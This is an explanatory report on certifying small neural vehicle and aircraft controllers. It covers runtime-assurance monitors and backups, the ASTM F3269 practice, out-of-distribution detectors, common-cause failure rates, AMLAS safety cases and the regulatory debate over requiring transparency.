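For a car heading towards an obstacle, the backup can be full braking. A car at speed v that slows at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), braking at 5 m/s², that is 40 metres.

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, but a monitor that switched from the network to the brakes 40 metres from an obstacle would act too late. Suppose the monitor checks the state every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, and the network may accelerate the car at 3 m/s² throughout. In those 0.4 seconds the car could travel 8.2 metres and reach 21.2 m/s, from which it needs 44.9 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch about 53 metres from the obstacle, or about 98 metres on a wet road that halves the braking rate.

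The same reasoning applies to the faulty centreline network. In the taxiing model, the pavement ends 6.5 metres from the centreline and each degree of steering moves the aircraft 0.1 metres sideways per step. If the nosewheel turns at most 15 degrees and gusts add at most 0.5 metres per step, the aircraft can move at most 2 metres in one step, so a monitor that hands control to a backup at 4.5 metres always acts before the aircraft leaves the pavement. An engineer can choose that threshold without knowing about the network's weight of 8. The backup is the rule u = −2x, which brings the aircraft from 6.5 metres to 5.7 and then closer, even against the strongest gust. Without a monitor, an aircraft that started at 6 metres under a steady gust of that strength left the pavement after three steps. With the monitor, it moves to 5.3 metres, then 4.7, then 4.3.

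But in this example the backup does the whole job, so the network is pointless. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller meets the requirements, because the assurance system adds cost and more components that can fail.

Realistic vehicles rarely have such simple recoverable sets. Engineers can calculate a set in advance, for instance with a barrier certificate, or have an onboard computer simulate the backup from the current state. Auto GCAS uses simulation and compares the predicted recovery path with a terrain map. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better for complex vehicles, but that its predictions become more sensitive to noise as the recovery takes longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines analysis done in advance with onboard calculation.

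Even the backup need not be proved safe beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. For example, a car could keep the last braking plan that passed the check and follow it if the next plan fails. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

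### The ASTM practice for aircraft

The standards body ASTM International has turned this design into requirements for aircraft developers. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) covered only uncrewed aircraft. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), is still mainly for uncrewed aircraft but allows some uses on crewed ones. It appears to be current, since ASTM's catalogue lists it as active, and so does a contents list from the Japanese standards body JSA, apparently for ASTM's 2026 volume.

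F3269-21 calls the untrusted part the complex function. This can be a neural network, but in the ground collision avoidance example it is the pilot. The developer builds a monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager around the complex function. The input manager checks that incoming data is plausible and consistent with other measurements, because the recovery functions may use only data that has passed such checks.

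The developer's central calculation is coverage, meaning the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The developer must ensure that nobody uses the system outside those conditions. For example, if a taxiing monitor needs satellite positioning and the backup works only on dry pavement, the system is covered only on dry pavement with good satellite reception.

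Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, whose second edition they helped to write, that the monitor, switch and backup need the assurance level that the controller's function would have required. If a wrong steering command could be catastrophic, all three need level A. Meeting that level is demanding, but developers know how to do it because traceability and structural coverage work for conventional software.

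EASA does not yet fully accept a runtime monitor in place of transparency. A monitor would help an applicant meet the agency's monitoring objectives, EXP-05 to EXP-07, but under Issue 02 it would not allow a neural controller to perform functions above level C. ASTM also warns developers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

### Flight and driving experiments

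*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of a runtime monitor on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, between 9 and 20 September 2024. The paper reports that the monitor passed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately pushed against the safety limits. The monitor blended the pilot's inputs with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly between them.

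A person acted as the untrusted controller in these flights, so the flights did not test how a network behaves near the limits. In principle this should not matter, since the guarantee is supposed to hold for any input. The small number of tests is a bigger limitation. The 14 tests show that the design works on a fast aircraft, but if they count as independent trials, they rule out only failure probabilities above about 19 per cent per test, at 95 per cent confidence.

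In flight tests of neural controllers, test teams have kept people as the final backup. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the safety of a planned test with two aircraft in formation. If anything unforeseen happens, the pilots of both aircraft take over and end the test. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that flew for two decades with a neural network in its flight control system and a safety pilot as the catch-all backup. A small drone flying unsupervised would have no such backup.

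In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used monitors that could switch from a neural controller to a backup, on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. They report that the backup prevented faults caused by the networks. For the pendulum, they could calculate the region from which the backup could restore balance. The rover's surroundings were too varied for complete equations, so they used limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a more exact method for driving. An onboard program computes every position the car could reach over a short period, and the backup takes over if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

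Nesti and colleagues also isolated the network from the safety functions on the same chip, because software for running large networks is hard to secure and its timing is unpredictable. A controller that fits in 300 kilobytes can run without a graphics processor or a full operating system, so it is less likely to trigger the backup by delivering commands late.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

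While a monitor of the recoverable set tracks where the vehicle is, another kind of monitor checks whether the controller's inputs still belong to the operational design domain. For camera images, engineers use an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates how much an image differs from the training data. It might reduce each image to a list of features, measure the distance to the nearest training images, and raise an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold.

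Researchers often compare detectors by their false alarm rate, which is the share of familiar images they flag when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Even a detector with a 5 per cent rate would be hard to use in a car, because at 30 images a second it would raise about 5,400 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row helps less than one might expect, because successive images are so similar that false alarms also come in runs.

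Most alarms could be false even if the detector judged whole drives instead of images. If one drive in 1,000 were outside the domain and the detector had the same error rates per drive, about 50 familiar drives would cause an alarm for every unfamiliar one it caught. It would also miss one unfamiliar drive in 20, which is a poor rate for a component meant to make up for an opaque controller. A developer would have to measure these error rates on the actual vehicle, since they depend on which unfamiliar conditions the testers choose. Nesti and colleagues mention such detectors as a possible addition to their design but leave them to future work.

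A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs can also flag safe ones and miss dangerous ones. The centreline network steers the wrong way at 7 metres, which is inside its 10-metre domain, so a monitor that checks only the domain's limits would not flag the error. A detector based on the training data might, because the data included few examples at that distance. But a detector that uses the controller's own features will miss whatever those features fail to distinguish. If the convolutional layers encode a seam of fresh tar as the edge of a lane, the detector will not flag the input as unusual.

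### Failing together

Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the misses are independent of the errors, an unsafe event occurs once in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is about the FAA's target for hazardous conditions, though neither the controller nor the monitor comes close to it alone.

Testing the controller and monitor separately also requires much less work. Demonstrating the controller's failure rate takes about 30,000 failure-free hours at 95 per cent confidence, and demonstrating the monitor's takes about 3,000 trials with artificial faults. Testing the combined system directly would take 30 million hours.

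The saving depends on independence. Low sun might blind a camera that both the controller and the monitor use. Let λ be the rate of controller errors, m the monitor's ordinary miss rate, and β the share of errors whose cause also disables the monitor. The rate of unsafe events is then

λ · (β + (1 − β) · m)

If β is only 1 per cent, the rate is 11 times as high, at 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one unsafe event in about 910,000 hours. The rate more than doubles unless β stays below about 0.1 per cent.

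Artificial faults can't establish this, because engineers choose the conditions in which they introduce them. Direct evidence would require about 3,000 natural errors, none with a shared cause. At one error in 10,000 hours, collecting them would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system would. Developers therefore have to use the design to argue for independence, for example by giving the monitor a radar where the controller uses a camera. F3269-21 likewise allows developers to combine monitors that use different methods and inputs.

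The backup can also fail, and if it does so in one activation out of 1,000, the original rate doubles. Hobbs and colleagues give the reliability of Auto GCAS as 98 per cent. If that means it would miss one impending crash in 50, it would allow an unsafe event every 500,000 hours with the controller in this example. That is a great improvement for a pilot who would otherwise have no protection, but it falls short of the target for hazardous conditions.

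A Simplex monitor based on the recoverable set should do better than this arithmetic suggests, because it allows for the worst possible command at every step and so doesn't have to detect the network's errors. Its misses come from wrong sensor readings, wrong assumptions about the vehicle, or hardware faults, and engineers have long experience with all of these.

### The cost of needless switching

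A monitor can always miss fewer unsafe events by intervening earlier, but needless interventions can also cause accidents. Suppose a car's monitor brakes hard without reason once every 100 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to a serious rear-end collision. The monitor then causes 10⁻⁶ serious collisions per hour, ten times the target rate of unsafe events it was meant to meet.

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "prevent collisions" below "do no harm" and "do not interfere". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started the recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot warned that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

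By that standard, a cautious car monitor does badly. If it can't measure the road's grip and always assumes a wet surface, it brakes at 98 metres on a dry day when 53 would do. At 20 metres per second, this is more than two seconds too early. More generally, Ullrich and colleagues write that switching from an AI to a traditional system at a safety threshold works for many kinds of system but limits what the AI can do.

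A controller that rarely approaches the threshold rarely triggers the backup. Understanding the controller can help achieve this, because engineers who find a fault by inspection can remove a whole class of interventions. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance is not a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. This is consistent with the formula, in which the rate of unsafe events rises in proportion to λ.

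### Trusted sensors and safe fallbacks

The case for a monitor is strongest when conventional sensors can measure the hazard and the vehicle has a safe fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German study of cargo delivery by uncrewed aircraft over unpopulated land. If the aircraft crosses a set boundary, the monitor ends the flight before it can reach a populated area. The monitor needs only a reliable position, and the aircraft can acceptably come down in an empty field. The safety of people in the populated area therefore hardly depends on whether anyone can explain the network flying the aircraft.

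Lane-keeping by camera is harder to monitor. The monitor has to locate the edge of the lane, and if it uses the same convolutional layers as the controller, it will mistake tar for the edge whenever the controller does. A precise map and satellite positioning could provide an independent measurement, but if they are accurate enough, a conventional program may be able to steer by them too. The neural controller is worth having mainly where such measurements are too coarse to steer by but still good enough to show that the car is leaving the road.

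Some hazards can't be measured with a simple sensor. Radar can detect a car ahead but not the color of a traffic light. A monitor for red lights needs a camera and, in practice, a second trained network, and the certifier has to ask the same questions about that network as about the first. The second network is easier to test because its task is narrower, but two networks trained on similar images may well misread the same unusual junction.

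There may also be no safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing is dangerous. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, although they can circle if they have enough height. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft has to fly close to the ground or to another aircraft. A neural controller built for landing would therefore have to be trustworthy without such a monitor.

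If a monitor gets the lane's position from a source other than the camera, it can contain any steering error made by an NCP's 19 units, so people have less need to understand those units. If the position comes only from the camera, the monitor cannot be relied on to catch errors that arise in the convolutional layers.

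## Fitting the evidence together: what a claim of transparency would have to demonstrate

Inspection, proof, testing and monitoring each leave gaps, and a certifier who receives four separate reports cannot easily tell whether one fills the gaps in another. A safety case joins the evidence into a single structured argument. Building that argument also shows which safety claims, if any, the statement "the network is small, and we understand each unit" supports.

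### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "from 72 km/h on a dry road, this car stops within 45 metres". The evidence might be a record of 20 braking tests in which it did so. The argument explains why those tests support the claim. In this case, the test car had the same brakes, tyres and load as the cars on sale, and the track was no grippier than an ordinary road. A critic who learns that the tyres were new can attack the argument without disputing the measurements. Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly.

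*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build such a case for a trained component. The method, from the University of York, is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, as the lane-keeping NCP did. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Developers work through these while they build the component, return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem, and complete an argument template at each stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence as the output of the whole process.

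The top claim in AMLAS is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, in the environment defined for it. Developers record the assumption that these requirements are the right ones and justify it in the safety case for the whole vehicle.

Developers can use tests, formal verification or both to show that a model meets a requirement. The people who carry out the verification must be sufficiently independent of the developers and use data the developers have not seen. A developer may add another kind of verification, but must supply the argument for it. Inspection of units would be added to the safety case this way, since the template has no existing place for it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness, so a claim about understanding counts only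 if the developer can connect it to one of these.

### A safety case for 19 units

An invented safety case covers a car that keeps its lane using a camera, convolutional layers and the 19 units of an NCP. The ODD is marked roads in dry daylight at up to 72 km/h. Under the safety assessment, the car may leave its lane at most once in 10 million hours. A monitor with its own source of position stops the car when it nears the edge of the lane. The monitor misses one controller error in 100, counting those whose cause misleads both the controller and the monitor. The controller may therefore make a dangerous error at most once in 100,000 hours, and the top claim of the safety case is that it meets this limit.

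Engineers have to turn this into a requirement on the network's output. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a limit on the size of the box that the network draws around each person. The box may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the person.

Suppose a lane-keeping network outputs the curvature of the path to follow, and the car has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. Engineers might require that the output never be wrong by more than 0.001 per metre for longer than a second. At 20 metres per second, an error of that size moves the car 0.2 metres sideways in the first second, which leaves time to correct it. But a constant error of 0.0009 per metre meets the requirement and still takes the car out of its lane in just over two seconds. A controller could pass every test written from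 this requirement and still be dangerous. Simulating the car's motion would expose the mistake in the requirement, which even complete knowledge of the network's 19 units would not reveal.

The case therefore needs a sub-claim about the requirements themselves, along with four others.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What a small, well-understood control part adds |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements on the controller are enough to keep the car in its lane | Hazard analysis, simulation of the car's motion, independent review | Now and then, a hint that a requirement is missing |
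| The data represent the ODD | A list of conditions with the number of examples of each, and a separate verification set | Ideas for conditions to add, but no proof that the list is complete |
| The trained controller meets the requirements on new inputs | 300,000 failure-free hours, mostly in simulation, and proofs about the recurrent part | Suspicious situations to test and an easier proof, but no replacement for the hours |
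| The version in the car behaves like the version that engineers verified | Both versions run on the same recordings, and timing measured on the car's processor | Engineers can compare all 19 states at every step, whether or not they understand them |
| The car contains the errors that remain | Tests of the monitor and backup, an argument for their independence, and records from service | A log of internal states that people can read |

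A small model helps most with the last two sub-claims. Hawkins and colleagues require the system to monitor the model's internal states as well as its outputs during operation, and to log any that are erroneous. Engineers could hardly set sensible limits for a million states, but they can for 19.

For the third sub-claim, suppose an inspection finds that unit 7 responds to left-hand bends. This supports the claim that the car stays in its lane in left-hand bends only if the unit responds in every such bend, the steering command depends strongly enough on the unit, and no other unit cancels its effect. Engineers can investigate the last two conditions within the 19 units, by clamping or by proof. The first condition needs tests because it involves everything from the road to the unit, including the convolutional layers.

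Suppose the unit responded in all 3,000 left-hand bends in the recordings. By the formula for failure-free trials, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one bend in 1,000. On a road with 60 left-hand bends an hour, that still allows a miss every 17 hours. To show with the same confidence that the unit misses at most one bend in 100,000 hours, they would need 18 million bends without a miss, or 300,000 hours of driving. The controller needed this same test before anyone described its units. Some misses would do no harm, so the developer could accept a higher rate for the unit than for the car. The developer would then need evidence of how often a miss takes the car out of its lane.

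Understanding how the controller works is more useful when it reveals a possible fault than when it supports the safety claim. If unit 7 also responds to a seam of fresh tar, the third sub-claim may be false, and testers can simulate seams to find out. A safety case that relies on inspection should therefore list the suspected faults that inspection raised and the outcome of investigating each.

The argument would be much stronger for a 19-unit controller that received offset, heading and speed from conventional sensors. The link from the road to the units would then depend on sensor accuracy, which engineers know how to measure, and a verifier might be able to prove the rest.

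### Five things to demonstrate

A developer who wants credit for understanding the units has to show that the descriptions are faithful, cover the ODD, relate to a named hazard or requirement, and hold for the version in the vehicle, and that an independent reviewer would interpret the units the same way. No single standard or paper sets out this list, which draws on several. Ward and Habli (2020) published a pattern for arguing interpretability in an assurance case. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) cites it for the point that an explanation has to suit the person receiving it.

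The demand for faithfulness draws on EASA's goal of a stronger link between inputs and outputs, and on Adebayo and colleagues' finding that some saliency maps hardly depend on what a network has learned. Engineers can test faithfulness by writing down what a description of a unit predicts before they interfere with that unit. If unit 7 supplies the steering for left-hand bends, clamping it should make the car run wide on those bends and change nothing elsewhere. Deleting the guard rails from simulated images should not affect the unit. Motzkus and Bernhard ran a related test on a large driving model by replacing single concepts with their average values. For NCPs, Lechner, Farsang, Wang and their colleagues relied mainly on maps, correlations and decision trees, which do not test a description's predictions by intervening on the network.

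Coverage depends on how developers define the domain. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the ODD of its trained component. The component's ODD is more detailed and gives each condition's distribution as well as its range. "Dry daylight" for the car might become ranges of brightness, sun angle and shadow contrast for the network, and the developer must trace each of these to the corresponding condition in the car's domain, if there is one. Hawkins and colleagues also want verification to cover the relevant combinations of conditions. Six conditions with five ranges each give 15,625 combinations, and recordings of ordinary driving will contain only some of them.

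To test coverage, engineers could state each description as a formula, such as "the response exceeds 0.5 whenever the road curves left by more than 0.002 per metre", and check it in every relevant combination of conditions, by simulation or, for the recurrent part, with a verifier. Damour and colleagues similarly compared the outputs of collision-avoidance networks with a table, box by box, but did not check what individual units do. Werner and colleagues' method would help produce the list of conditions, but they caution that it meets only some of EASA's objectives and cannot complete an assurance case.

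Traceability in DO-178C is based on the link to a hazard or requirement, and AMLAS applies the same principle by tying verification evidence to a safety requirement. One way to test for this link is to delete a description from the safety case and see whether any claim loses support. "Unit 12 follows the car's speed" may be true, yet deleting it might not weaken any claim. The test takes an afternoon, but it requires a safety case, and none appears to have been published for an NCP. The SMIRK case shows that researchers can publish one for a trained component.

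Bezzecchi and colleagues' concern about conversion is one reason to check that the descriptions hold for the version in the vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues also require developers to repeat the deployment stage after every update. Quantising the network and compiling it for the car's processor are supposed to leave its function almost unchanged, so engineers can run the original and converted versions on the same recordings and compare the 19 states at every image, about two million values per hour of driving. If the two versions' states stay close, the old descriptions still apply to those recordings. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for an NCP.

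Retraining can give a unit a new role, so engineers have to repeat the tests of faithfulness and coverage each time they retrain a controller. Wang and colleagues retrained several controllers but did not report whether each unit kept its role.

AMLAS also calls for an independent reading. Hawkins and colleagues say that people may have to evaluate a property such as interpretability, and give the example of a system that diagnoses eye disease and produces a labelled map of the retina as an intermediate step. Evaluators could show clinicians this map without the diagnosis to test whether it is clear enough by itself. For an NCP, one team could write descriptions of the 19 units, and a second team could try to match each description to its unit using only recordings. Guessing would give one correct match on average, and five or more only about four times in 1,000, so even five correct matches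 would show that the descriptions convey specific information about the units.

Both teams might make the same mistake, such as taking guard rails for bends, so a good score on the matching test would not show that the descriptions are true. The test therefore needs the experiment with planted faults alongside it. Nobody seems to have run either on an NCP. The closest evidence is the apartment-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people who could see a model's workings were worse at catching its large errors.

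### Qualifying the tools that explain

The programs engineers use to draw the maps, fit the trees and clamp the units can contain errors. If a mapping tool swaps units 7 and 8, both descriptions are wrong even though the controller has not changed. The aviation standard for such tools is DO-330, or ED-215 in Europe. LDRA's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations*, a tool vendor's guide, says the aim is to make a tool dependable in proportion to the risk from its errors. Another vendor's guide, AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, lists five qualification levels, TQL-1 to TQL-5, and says each domain can set its own criteria for choosing among them.

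Under DO-178C, which covers airborne software, a tool needs qualification if developers use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required activity and nobody checks its output. The most demanding level, TQL-1, is for tools that could insert an error into level A software, such as a code generator. A tool that only checks other work can miss an error but can't insert one, so it usually needs TQL-5. For level A and B software, it needs the stricter TQL-4 if developers also use its results to justify skipping another activity.

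By the same reasoning, an explanation tool would need no qualification if engineers used it only to find suspicious situations and then tested each one. If a developer wanted to run fewer tests because of the tool's output, the tool would need qualification at TQL-5 or TQL-4. That requirement is modest, but qualification establishes only that the tool computes what its specification requires. Only a test of faithfulness can show that the method is informative, since a qualified version of VisualBackprop would still leave out the 19 units.

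EASA has so far planned a link to DO-330 only for surrogate models, and only in domains that lack guidance on software assurance. A surrogate model stands in for a slower, more exact simulation. Applicants have to record how accurate the original is and deal with the extra uncertainty, because the surrogate may be "another step away from reality". EASA does not extend this to explanations, but a decision tree that stands in for a unit is a surrogate in much the same sense. A developer who offers such trees as evidence should at least report how much the trees disagree with the units, and in which conditions.

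### Whether regulators should require transparency

So far the developer has chosen whether to claim credit for transparency, but pilots' organisations want regulators to insist on it. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a December 2025 joint position paper by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), calls black boxes "unsuitable" for aircraft and safety systems. It uses the term for systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or trace. The two organisations want AI certified to the same standard as any other system, and its workings open to scrutiny so that people can investigate failures and make improvements. The ECA repeated these demands in *Navigating the Runway*, Halldale's trade magazine article about EASA's proposed rules.

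The argument for equal treatment has some merit, because developers cannot trace individual weights to requirements as DO-178C expects them to trace code. An authority that approves a neural controller on other grounds is making an exception, even if it has good reasons.

However, the pilots' position gives little support to small neural controllers. ECA and IFALPA want AI to present options, and want the pilot to choose among them, start any action and be able to override it. A 19-unit network that steers by itself does not meet these conditions, no matter how well people understand it.

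EASA's approach is to limit what opaque systems may do. It told Halldale that the proposed rules keep an initial limit on criticality and bar safety-related systems from learning in service.

Those who, like Levy and Perl, think only behaviour should count can point to driverless cars, which carry paying passengers although their software includes very large trained networks. In the United States, no federal agency approves a new car design before sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and states decide whether to require permits for driverless operation.

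California's 2018 rules, under which Waymo and Cruise obtained their driverless permits, relied heavily on manufacturers' own statements. To deploy driverless cars for public use, a company had to certify that the cars could not drive themselves outside their ODD, were designed to be able to obey traffic law, and would keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. It also had to certify that it had tested the cars and was satisfied that they were safe. It did not have to explain what any part of a network does. Waymo has separately published an account of its safety case, which covers the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. A newer California law also concerns behaviour. Since July 2026, it has allowed police to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

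These permits show that a regulator can allow large networks on the road without understanding them. They are weaker evidence that behaviour is enough for certification, because they rest on a manufacturer's declaration rather than an independent assessor's finding. Cars also have two advantages that a new flight controller lacks: they can usually stop when something goes wrong, and a large fleet soon covers enough miles for comparison with human drivers.

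Transparency is also useful for investigating accidents, such as one in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. An investigation commissioned by Cruise found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. The investigators needed records of what the software had inferred, but not a description of its units.

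McDermid and colleagues take a position between the two sides by asking who needs an explanation, and when. A regulator needs an explanation of the whole model before approving it. After an accident, an investigator needs that explanation as well as explanations of particular outputs. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations would help the driver of an automated car while it is driving. A more powerful and less interpretable model may therefore be justifiable if investigators can still analyse incidents. *IEEE P7001*, on a proposed transparency standard, likewise treats a data recorder like those used on aircraft as essential in autonomous systems, and recommends that investigators also get details of the internal decision process where possible.

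McDermid and colleagues also see a role for explanations beyond investigation. They compared two networks for a clinical advice system, with accuracies of 86.5 and 87.1 per cent. The more accurate one gave noticeable weight to age and gender, while the other gave them almost none and relied more on features that a clinician would consider. A regulator who saw only the accuracies would have had no reason to ask about this difference. McDermid and colleagues add that ignoring a patient's gender does not make a network unbiased, so the explanation raises the question of bias but does not settle it. They think explainability could become a key part of assurance cases, partly because they doubt that assurance of machine learning will become as rigorous as that of conventional software.

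Explanations are nonetheless better suited to investigation than to approval. An approval covers every input in the ODD, so a description that fails once in a million bends may be inadequate. An investigation concerns one recorded sequence of inputs, so the description has to be faithful only for those few seconds. Engineers can replay the drive, clamp the 19 units individually or in combination, and see which change would have kept the car in its lane, provided that a simulator can redraw the images for the new path.

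If the replay shows that unit 7 responded to a seam of tar, engineers can add tar seams to the training data and tests for the next version. They still won't know why the original data contained so few. McDermid and colleagues stress that explanation methods can describe a model but not justify it, so the people who chose the data would have to answer that question.
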